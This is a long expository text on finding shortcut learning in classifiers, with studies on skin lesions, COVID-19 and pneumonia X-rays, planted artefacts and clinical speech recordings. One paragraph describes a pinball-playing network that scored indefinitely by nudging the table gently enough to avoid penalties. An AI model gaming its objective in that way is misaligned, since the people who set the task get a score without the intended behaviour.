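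Once a developer has a few examples, the CAV h gives every other image a score, h · a, where a is the image's activations. For activations of (2, 1, 3) and a vector of (0.5, 0, 1), the score is 1 + 0 + 3 = 4. The developer inspects the highest-scoring images, corrects their artefact labels, recomputes the vector and repeats. This also exposed errors in the existing labels, because the very highest-scoring images among those labelled as free of rulers or pacemakers did contain them. CAVs generally found affected images better than the best single unit did, but their performance depended heavily on the layer. For example, they could detect pacemakers in later layers but not in earlier ones.

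To locate the artefact in an image, the program passes the separate products, here 1, 0 and 3, back to the pixels as relevance. It then applies a threshold to the resulting heatmap to get an outline. For the black circle, the outlines overlapped poorly with the true region because the networks responded mainly to the circle's edge. The best layer for finding affected images was not always the best for locating the artefact.

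### Where the search breaks down

Delzer and Bender measured how well SpRAy could label every image in a data set by whether it contained a known artefact. They used nine versions of their data sets. In the symmetric versions, the artefact matched the class in 98% of cases. In the asymmetric versions, one value of the artefact occurred in half the images of one class and 2% of the images of the other. They did not alter the follicle images.

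SpRAy gave usable labels for five of the nine versions. The accuracies below are the shares of correct labels in the groups that SpRAy identified, from the worst of the four groups to the best.

| Version | Artefact | Accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Red squares, symmetric | Brightness of the background | 82% to 100% |
| Red squares, asymmetric | Brightness of the background | 98% to 100% |
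| Smiling faces, symmetric | Opacity of a watermark | 20% to 99% |
| Tissue from two hospitals, asymmetric | Colour cast | 65% to 100% |
| Ovarian follicles | Size | 63% to 97% |

The 20% figure is for images of people who are not smiling, with an opaque watermark. There were 10 such images, but SpRAy put 30 in the group, and only 6 of those belonged there. The labels for the two common groups in the same data set were over 99% accurate.

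The search produced no usable labels for either version of the blond hair data, where the artefact was the person's sex. A network may recognise sex from many features, such as a beard, make-up or the shape of the chin, so the heatmaps share no single pattern. Delzer and Bender also dropped one version of the tissue images and one of the smiling faces. They write that they dropped the symmetric version of the smiling faces, but their results include it and omit the asymmetric one.

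Even the successes took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and then drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional maps. The best layer varied between data sets, and clear heatmaps did not guarantee clear groups. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the artefact could have reached the same results. The test was also deliberately hard, with only about 10 images in each rare group. Unlike the horse tag, which was either present or absent, the watermark was on every photograph and varied only in opacity.

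Some of the failures revealed other artefacts. A few tissue images had a black bar across part of the picture. In the symmetric version, these images all happened to be in the healthy class, and SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of by colour cast. In the blond hair data, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted these groups as errors because they wanted labels for a particular artefact. A developer looking for unknown artefacts would have found these groups useful, but might have stopped there and missed the colour cast.

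A search can also raise false alarms. In the preprint *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tested 12 detection methods on simulated activations in which some dimensions differed between two demographic groups. Three methods reported a shortcut every time, even when the groups did not differ. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms but would have missed a weak difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which triggered only five methods. The comparison did not include CAVs. Pathak and colleagues list high false positive rates and a lack of validation as weaknesses of diagnostics that work without labels, such as clustering a model's internal representations.

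### Who decides that a cluster is an artefact

The programs find groups of cases that a model treats alike, and people have to decide whether the reason is legitimate. Pahde and colleagues stress that unusual model behaviour can be medically valid but rarely needed, for example for a rare form of a disease, and they leave the decision to domain experts. Some programs rank the groups by how clearly they separate from the rest, which helps experts choose where to look first but doesn't explain what a group means.

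The expert needs to know both the subject and how the data were collected. For example, working out whether a bluish tint comes from the lesion or the camera takes knowledge of dermatology and of how the clinic took its photographs. Skin markings are harder to classify. Pahde and colleagues count them as artefacts, though they accept that such markings can have a medical meaning. If dermatologists draw them around suspicious lesions, a marking is also a surrogate for the dermatologist's opinion, like the antibiotic order in the invented hospital. It might predict melanoma well, but it would be missing before a dermatologist had examined the lesion, which is when the model would be most needed.

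The decision also depends on what the model is for. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Water is a different kind of cue from the copyright tag, because boats are usually on water. Relying on it might be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, but it would not be for finding wrecks.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a network that played a pinball video game. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers, because the network had learned to score indefinitely by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid a penalty. They call this a rational way to maximise the score, but note that a real pinball machine would end the game after a few strong nudges.

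## How well explanations reveal planted artefacts

The copyright tag on the horse photographs shows that explanations can reveal an artefact, but not how often they miss one. Nobody knows how many artefacts remain undiscovered in natural collections, so researchers measure this by planting their own. They add an artefact to the training images of one class, train a model, verify that the model relies on the artefact, and check whether an explanation shows this. They also need a second model that ignores the artefact, because an explanation that highlights the artefact for that model is a false alarm.

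The verification step matters because planting an artefact makes it predictive of the label but doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) judges explanations by what influences the model's output, regardless of what determines the label. It measures the true importance of a part S of an input x as f(x) − f(x without S), the change in the output when S is removed. If removing the "PORTABLE" marker lowers the model's output from 90% to 40%, the marker's importance is 50 percentage points.

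### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Suppose an engineer receives a finished model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays, and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) investigated whether explanations would help her find out. Their models sorted hand X-rays into five age groups, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and dog photographs into ten breeds. In one class of each data set, they planted a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

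To check whether a model relied on an artefact, Adebayo and colleagues added the artefact to images that the model had not assigned to the class paired with it. The spurious score is the fraction of these images that the model then assigned to that class. If adding the tag moves 90 of 100 hand X-rays into the "pre-puberty" group, the score is 0.9. They counted a model as reliant if it scored above 0.85 for one of the artefacts, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class.

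They tested four feature attributions: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network. They compared heatmaps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for hand X-rays with the tag:

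| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known artefact: reliant model on a tagged film, and an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown artefact: reliant and normal models on an untagged film | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: reliant and normal models on a tagged film | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
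| False alarm: normal model on a tagged film, and the ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

A high value is good in the first row and bad in the others. The first row shows that the heatmaps of reliant models marked the tag when the film had one. The values were lower for knees (0.47 to 0.76) and higher for dogs (0.71 to 0.88). But the values in the last row are nearly as high as those in the first, so models that ignored the tag also produced heatmaps that marked it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the model relied on it. In the dog photographs, the gradient heatmaps of normal models resembled the ideal heatmap slightly more (0.76) than those of reliant models did (0.71).

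Guided backpropagation had the best value in the first row, but its heatmaps also changed least between the two models. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods of this kind are insensitive to the later layers of a network, so guided backpropagation's good result is weak evidence about the model.

With the blur, the values in the first row fell to between 0.13 and 0.21 for hands and were at most 0.35 in every data set. Even an engineer who suspected the blur could not have confirmed it from these heatmaps. A blur is a property of the whole background, much like the sepia tint that LIME cannot represent.

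The second row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that heatmaps of untagged films would not alert anyone to the artefact. By their rule of thumb, though, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the two models' heatmaps differed considerably. To tell how much of that difference comes from the artefact, one would need to know how much the heatmaps of two normal models differ. The conclusion is still plausible because, in practice, the engineer has only one model and nothing to compare it with.

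Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept scores, which use concept activation vectors, revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those artefacts directly, but did not reveal reliance on the blur. The scores did not falsely indicate reliance in normal models. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not distinguish reliant models from normal ones. The other kind of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on the model's error for a given image. For a tagged film, a reliant model's most influential training images included more tagged ones, but an engineer would have to choose a tagged film and notice the tags. A standard quality measure for such rankings, the share of top images from the correct class, even improved when the model relied on an artefact.

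### What people noticed

Heatmap similarity is only a substitute for what a person would conclude, so Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people. About half had trained a machine learning model, and about a quarter had no familiarity with the field. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible artefacts and did not tell the other. The median ratings were:

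| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Reliant model, not told | Reliant model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation led participants who had not been told about the artefacts to clearly reject models that relied on them. Among participants who had been told, only those who used concept scores rejected these models, giving them a median rating of 2, compared with 4 without explanations. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective for unknown artefacts. The results in their table are slightly more favourable. All three explanations lowered the median rating that uninformed participants gave the reliant models from 4 to 3, and the researchers mark these results as statistically significant. With influential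 training images, however, the median rating was also 3 for normal models, so participants may only have become more cautious.

Ribeiro and colleagues had reported a much more encouraging result six years earlier. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the model had labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow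 as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

Differences between the two studies probably explain most of the apparent conflict. The snow was large and easy to name, and it determined nearly every output. Twelve students had thought of it before they saw any explanation, presumably because both errors suggested it. The students had also learned about machine learning, and being asked how the model told the animals apart encouraged them to look for a rule. Adebayo and colleagues' participants had more varied backgrounds and had to decide whether to recommend a model, which requires more than noticing something odd.

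Ribeiro and colleagues also had no normal model for comparison, and every student saw the explanations. Their experiment therefore cannot show how often LIME would have made students suspect that a model relied on the background when it actually used the animal. It also cannot separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of asking students twice.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the husky-and-wolf test with better controls, as one of three tasks in a study of 1,150 people. Participants saw images with the model's outputs. Some also saw heatmaps, and a control group saw maps that marked visually striking regions without using the model. Participants then predicted the model's output for new images without any heatmap, which tested whether they had learned the model's rule rather than whether they liked or trusted the model.

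By the third round, people without heatmaps predicted 62.9% of the model's outputs correctly, and those shown control heatmaps predicted 61.4%. Guessing would give 50%. People who saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal activations, reached 84.1%. Those who saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad or from occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn, reached about 78%. Since the control heatmaps didn't help, the heatmaps that did must have conveyed something about the model.

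The benefit was smaller when participants had to learn how a model distinguished types of leaf, a task that non-experts find difficult. In the third round, accuracy was 78.6% without heatmaps and at most 86.3% with them. In the last task, a strong general-purpose classifier had misclassified half the images, and no method helped overall. Colin and colleagues also found that faithfulness scores did not predict which methods would help people. Explanations can therefore teach people about a background rule they didn't know in advance, but they don't help with every kind of model error.

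### Evidence that people cannot see

People might fail to detect an artefact because the explanation contains no information about it, or because they cannot recognise the information. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these possibilities in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by replacing the person with a classifier. For each planted artefact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 normal models. They then trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where guessing would give 0.5.

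The score comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average error in bits (cross-entropy loss) is

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of reliant models and those of normal ones. D is 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fell too far short of the ideal for this formula to be useful, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

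They criticise Adebayo and colleagues' measures as hard to interpret and impossible to compare across kinds of explanation. In a test with artificial heatmaps, pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-artefact measure, close to the 1.000 of a perfect heatmap. On the divergence measure, noise scored 0.512 and the perfect heatmap 0.823. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two images of pure noise, so the result probably depends on how one prepares the heatmaps. This sensitivity is a good reason not to read much into small differences in similarity.

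Cardozo and colleagues then tested real explanations on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image as the artefact:

| Explanation | Flat shapes: square, stripe, noise | Three-dimensional shapes: square, stripe, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.80, 0.83, 0.72 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89, 0.88, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.87, 0.70 |
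| Extracted concepts | 0.72, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.60, 0.72, 0.57 |

All the scores are above 0.5. With the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier used heatmaps to identify models that relied on the artefact almost perfectly, even when the image lacked the artefact and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues write that these heatmaps show no obvious sign that a person could use to identify such models.

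This result partly answers Adebayo and colleagues by showing that the explanations of reliant and normal models can differ systematically when the artefact is absent from the image. But the classifier learned from 140 labelled models, half of them reliant on that same artefact. An engineer who has one model and does not suspect an artefact has no such training data. The classifier may also have detected some side effect of training on altered images rather than the reliance itself. The result is a reason to look for better ways of reading explanations, but the engineer cannot yet use it.

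### Heatmaps that follow whatever stands out

The false alarms in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments may have occurred because attributions highlight striking parts of an image whatever the model has learned. *Feature salience* tests this with 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and a translucent watermark made of a logo and text. In the confounded condition, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced condition, half of each had it, so the watermark was unrelated to the animal. In the third condition, no training image had it.

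The networks trained on confounded images relied on the watermark, and their AUROC fell from 0.92 on similarly confounded test images to 0.79 on balanced ones. The researchers then gave every network the same test images with and without the watermark and applied five attribution methods: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values), deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) and two versions of LRP. They compared these with two baselines that don't use a model, an edge-detection filter and the raw image.

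The average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area, divided by the average over the whole image, was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it in all three conditions. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network had been trained on confounded or balanced images explained only 2% to 3%. That difference was in the right direction and statistically significant, but far too small for a developer to see in a heatmap. The watermark's importance was highest for networks trained without watermarks.

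Part of the reason is that Gradient SHAP compared each image with an all-zero baseline, and bright pixels, which have high values, are furthest from zero. When the researchers reversed the pixel values, so that dark pixels had the high ones, Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermarked area less importance than it received without the watermark. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave it more, which suggests that they respond to edges.

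A second experiment made whole photographs of animals and vehicles lighter or darker. For every method except deconvolution, the importance given to lightness rose and fell with the brightness of the test image, regardless of what the network had learned. Deconvolution gave lightness extra importance in altered images only when the network had been trained on confounded images, as one would hope.

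These results are a serious challenge to treating a highlighted watermark as proof of a shortcut, but they do not show that all the highlighting was false. The networks that had never seen a watermark had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean test images and 0.85 on confounded ones. The unfamiliar watermark evidently influenced their outputs, so some of the highlighting correctly described the model. The highlighting is harder to justify for the balanced networks, which scored 0.89 with or without watermarks in the test images, although even there the watermark may have acted as a suppressor. The ratio also ignores the sign of the relevance, and all the networks had similar, fairly small architectures.

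*Feature salience* gives reason to re-examine earlier successes, including the discovery of the copyright tag on the horse photographs. That discovery is better supported than most because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing photographs. The tag's visibility alone probably does not explain its prominence either, since the neural network's heatmaps centred on the horse and rider instead.

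### How much the developer has to suspect

Explanations most readily revealed planted artefacts that were visible and had a definite place or shape, such as a tag, stripes or a snowy background. Their visibility also makes false alarms likely, at least for small bright marks. Artefacts that alter the texture or sharpness of a whole region are much harder to find, and Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that knowing about them in advance may not be enough to find them.

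Even when the artefact is a visible tag, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the heatmap for an image that contains the tag and for the class the tag accompanies. Someone who inspects only tagged films from the wrong class, or untagged films from the right one, may see nothing unusual. Concept scores depend even more on already suspecting the artefact, because they need examples of it. Programs that propose concepts automatically by cutting images into segments reduce this need only slightly. In Adebayo and colleagues' test, such a program isolated the tag in 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

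People can also suspect an artefact without seeing an explanation, as 12 students did when they thought of snow after seeing two mistakes. Once a developer suspects a particular artefact, a heatmap is no longer the best evidence. Adebayo and colleagues determined which models relied on an artefact by adding it to images and counting how often the output changed.

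## Testing a suspected artefact in medical images and recordings

If a developer suspects that a model relies on a feature, such as a tag in the images, they can change that feature in each test image, keep everything else the same, run the model again, and count how often the output changes. This test works just as well when nobody planted the feature.

Researchers can make the change in four main ways. They can mask the feature with a black or grey box, or insert the feature into images that lack it. They can inpaint it by having a generative network fill the region with plausible pixels. They can also train a network to redraw the whole image so that it resembles the other class. Comparing this counterfactual image with the original shows what the network altered.

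All four have the same weakness, which is that an edited image may be unlike anything in the training data (out-of-distribution), so the model's output for it may be arbitrary. If the output changes when a grey box covers a marker, the box itself may have caused the change. Researchers therefore need controls, such as making the same kind of edit where it should not matter.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

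In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used both inpainting and insertion. They took skin images from ISIC, a public archive in which many photographs include a coloured patch for calibrating colour. A patch appeared beside 8,973 of the 19,298 benign lesions and none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They trained a standard network on 80% of the images and classified a lesion as malignant if the network's predicted probability of malignancy was at least 0.4.

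They then inpainted the patches out of the benign test images and pasted patches into the malignant ones, discarding images in which a patch overlapped the lesion. They summarised the effect as a mean absolute deviation:

MAD = (1/n) × Σ |P(x′) − P(x)|

Here P is the probability the network gives to the correct class, x is an original image, x′ is its edited copy, and n is the number of images. This measure does not show the direction of a change, so they also counted how many outputs moved towards the wrong class and how many crossed the threshold.

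When Nauta and colleagues removed the patch, 99.7% of the benign images moved towards "malignant", by an average of 0.268, and 21.1% crossed the threshold. Inserting a patch beside malignant lesions had a much larger effect, reducing the share that the network recognised from 88.6% to 19.1%. Testing only removal would have made the network's reliance on patches look modest, because most benign lesions still look benign without one. They also suspect that patches occur more often in the easier images.

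To check whether inpainting itself affected the model's output, they inpainted random ellipses in images that had no patch. The share of malignant lesions the model recognised fell only from 90.2% to 87.0%. In a few images the output dropped because the inpainting had erased a ruler, so rulers may be a second artefact.

A second network served as another control. Nauta and colleagues trained it on images from which they had inpainted all the patches, so it could not have learned to associate patches with benign lesions:

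| Correctly classified | Original network | Network trained without patches |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, patch removed | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, no patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, patch inserted | 19.1% | 51.2% |

The last row illustrates the out-of-distribution problem. Inserting a patch made the second network miss about a third of the malignant lesions, although its training images contained no patches. Inpainting the same areas had little effect, so the patches caused the errors, not the loss of the skin beneath them. Nauta and colleagues think the patches may have been too unlike the training images for the network to handle reliably.

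A large drop after an insertion is therefore not enough to prove that a model has learned a shortcut. The evidence that the original network learned one is still strong, because its drop was about twice as large and it also responded to the removal of patches. But subtracting one drop from the other would not isolate the shortcut's effect, because the original network had been trained on images with patches, though never beside a malignant lesion.

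### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

In 2020 many groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes training similar networks to find out what such networks relied on. In the first data set, the 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any systematic difference between the two sources matched the label perfectly. In the second data set, all the X-rays came from one region of Spain, but the positive and negative ones still came from different collections.

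DeGrave and colleagues report that the networks had AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new films from the same sources, but 0.70 and 0.76 when they tested each network on the other data set. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost about half their advantage over guessing. Simpler models did no better. The gap also persisted when the researchers counted Spanish films as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in how the data sets defined a positive case probably does not explain it.

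To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues first computed heatmaps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines instead of using one. Their baselines were COVID-negative training films. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the edges of the film, the diaphragm, or the laterality marker, a letter or token that identifies the left or right side of the body. These markers looked different in the positive and negative sources. But *Feature salience* found that heatmaps can highlight a conspicuous mark whatever the network has learned, so the heatmaps alone were weak evidence.

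DeGrave and colleagues then made counterfactual images with a method called CycleGAN. One network, G, turns negative films into positive-looking ones, and another, F, does the reverse. Two further networks learn to distinguish generated films from real ones, while G and F learn to produce films that those networks misclassify as real. To keep G and F from producing unrelated films, the training also penalises the difference between a negative film X and F(G(X)), the result of converting X to a positive-looking film and back.

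The generated films differed from the originals in lung opacity, as a radiologist would expect, but also in laterality markers, annotations and borders. The COVID-19 classifiers usually assigned these films to the new class. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that CycleGAN had altered most of the features the classifiers used. This slightly overstates the result, because the test shows only that the alterations together were enough to change the output. CycleGAN learns what distinguishes the two groups of films without access to the classifiers, so it can suggest shortcuts but cannot show which ones the classifiers use.

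DeGrave and colleagues therefore also edited films by hand, one feature at a time. They swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative film, and in another negative film they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tend to appear in positive films. As a control, they made 1,000 similar edits with random patches of the same size. The table gives the output in log odds, where 0 means a probability of 50%. The last column follows from DeGrave and colleagues' reported p-values.

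| Edit | Output before | Output after | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film gets the negative film's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative film gets the positive film's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative film moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | 4 of 1,000 |

The second edit raised the probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost exactly 50%. The other two edits changed the output substantially but left it on the same side of 50%. These figures come from individual films, so they show that the marker and shoulder position can influence the output, but not how often they determine it.

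Testing at new hospitals had revealed a problem, but it could not show how much of the remaining accuracy came from shortcuts, because some shortcuts work at more than one hospital. Shoulder position differed between positive and negative films in both data sets, so it could have helped the networks on the external films too. The researchers also found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, at hospitals they were not trained on. If COVID-19 were more common in one sex, a network could exploit that at any hospital.

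DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure it directly. They showed that the networks responded to shoulder position, but they showed only that a network could use the patient's sex.

### When most of the film identifies the hospital

Editing one feature reveals little if the same information is available elsewhere in the image. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled "pneumonia" was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% at Indiana.

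A network trained on films from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new films from the two combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone, 0.733 on NIH films alone and 0.815 on Indiana films. The combined figure was higher because knowing the hospital helped greatly to predict pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the films with pneumonia, and the NIH about 80% of those without. A rule that ignored the image and ranked films by hospital had an AUROC of 0.861. For a rule with only two possible outputs, the AUROC is the average of two such shares, here about 0.86.

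A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for over 99.9% of the films from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Laterality markers were particularly informative, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. If a developer painted out the marker, the hospital would therefore still be recognisable, and the developer might wrongly conclude from an unchanged output that the model did not use the hospital's identity.

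Zech and colleagues changed the training data instead of the images. They put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while varying how it was divided between the two. They then trained networks on each set:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC on new films from both | AUROC on Indiana films |
|---|---|---|---|
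| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on films from the same two systems, but they didn't improve as much on films from Indiana. Since Zech and colleagues set the imbalance themselves, this is good evidence that it caused the networks to rely on which hospital a film came from. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 films showed pneumonia.

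Using a model in only one hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common in the ward films (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency films with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

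### Hiding the relevant anatomy

A developer who has no particular artefact in mind can hide the part of the image that should matter. If the model still performs well, something else in the image must carry information about the label. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues did this in *Mask of Truth* (2025) with 93,203 chest X-rays and five conditions, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart. They blacked out either the lungs or everything except the lungs, using either the lung outline or a rectangle around the lungs as the boundary. They trained separate networks on each kind of masked X-ray and on full X-rays.

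Networks trained only on films with a black rectangle over the lungs still reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model that used the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-rays. Because the masked test films resembled the training films, the result reliably shows that information about the label exists outside the lungs. It does not show that a network trained on full films would use that information.

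Sourget and colleagues also tested the networks trained on full films. For all five conditions, these networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible, where some did no better than chance. This test is more direct evidence of what the networks use, but it has the out-of-distribution problem, because the networks were not trained on films with blacked-out areas. Hiding only the lungs may also disturb a network less than hiding everything else.

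A model can legitimately use some information outside the lungs, such as the size of the heart or fluid around the lungs, which may show beyond their outline. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to examine 75 films with various masks or none. The resident found two of the 35 cases in films with the lungs hidden. One was an enlarged heart, still visible because the mask followed the outline of the lungs. The resident also found full films difficult without other information about the patient, so comparing the resident with a model is informative but not entirely fair to the resident.

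The same test on 1,345 photographs of the retina shows how a mask can add information. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested without the disc had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.44, close to guessing, and those that saw only the disc had an AUROC of 0.78, which suggests that the networks were not using a shortcut. But when Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma photographs alone, the AUROC rose to 1.0. The networks were apparently using the size of the visible area, so they may also have been using the size of the disc, which on its own is not a sign of glaucoma. Hiding or showing a whole organ cannot reveal this kind of shortcut, because the misleading feature is part of the organ.

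More realistic edits could avoid some of these problems. Sourget and colleagues mention two methods based on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Both restrict the edit to a chosen region, and one, RadEdit, also lets the user mark a region that must stay unchanged.

*Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having "framing sensitivity" if its output changes when the surroundings of the evidence change while the evidence stays the same. But one of the paper's measures of framing sensitivity is how much of a heatmap lies outside the lungs. That measure describes an explanation, not the model's response to an edit, so it cannot replace the tests above.

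### Silence in clinical recordings

Removing the speech from a recording is equivalent to hiding the lungs in an image. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, cite an earlier study that detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of a widely used collection of recordings. They investigated whether five other collections have similar problems.

The researchers used a voice detector to find the parts without speech and joined them. They then trained one classifier on these parts, another on the first second of each recording, and a third on the full recordings. They tested each classifier on speakers who were not in its training data. The first second contained no detected speech in 85% of the recordings in TORGO, the collection for dysarthria (slurred or weak speech caused by a neurological disorder), and in 84% of those in DAIC-WoZ, the collection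 for depression.

The table shows weighted F1 scores, which average the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to class size. The input consisted of numerical features from wav2vec 2.0, a network for processing speech.

| Collection | What the classifier predicts | First second | No speech | Full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| DAIC-WoZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
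| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that recordings contain substantial predictive information outside the intended speech. The evidence is clearest for UCLASS, which contains only people who stutter, so the classifier had to predict where each recording was made. Silence evidently contains information about the room or the equipment. If a clinic recorded its patients in one room and healthy volunteers in another, a classifier could use that information to tell the two groups apart.

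The results for the disorders are more mixed. In DAIC-WoZ, about 76% of participants are not depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. The score of 0.74, with or without speech, is only slightly better. TORGO has 15 speakers and MDVR-KCL has 37, and Jouaiti and Ma tested on about a fifth of each group, or roughly three and seven people. With other features, removing background noise raised the no-speech score for MDVR-KCL from 0.52 to 0.87, which suggests that such small tests are unstable. In both Parkinson's collections, the table shows a clear benefit from including speech.

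For TORGO, loudness features had the largest Shapley values. Loudness depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker as well as on the voice. Jouaiti and Ma equalised the loudness of the recordings, but the no-speech score remained high, at 0.92, so loudness was not the only cue available. Some of the other cues may be medical, since dysarthria affects breathing and a voice detector may classify a breath as silence.

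As with the masked X-rays, most of these classifiers were trained on the restricted input. Their results show what information a collection contains, but not whether a classifier trained on full recordings uses it. Jouaiti and Ma say that they have not identified the sources of the cues or shown that all the performance comes from artefacts.

### From a cause of the output to an artefact

If changing only the marker changes the model's output, and comparable edits elsewhere have much less effect, the marker is a cause of the output for that model and those images. This doesn't show that the marker is an artefact, because erasing the white patch from a pneumonia film would also change a good model's output. To show that a feature has no medical relevance, researchers need evidence about patients and about how the data were produced.

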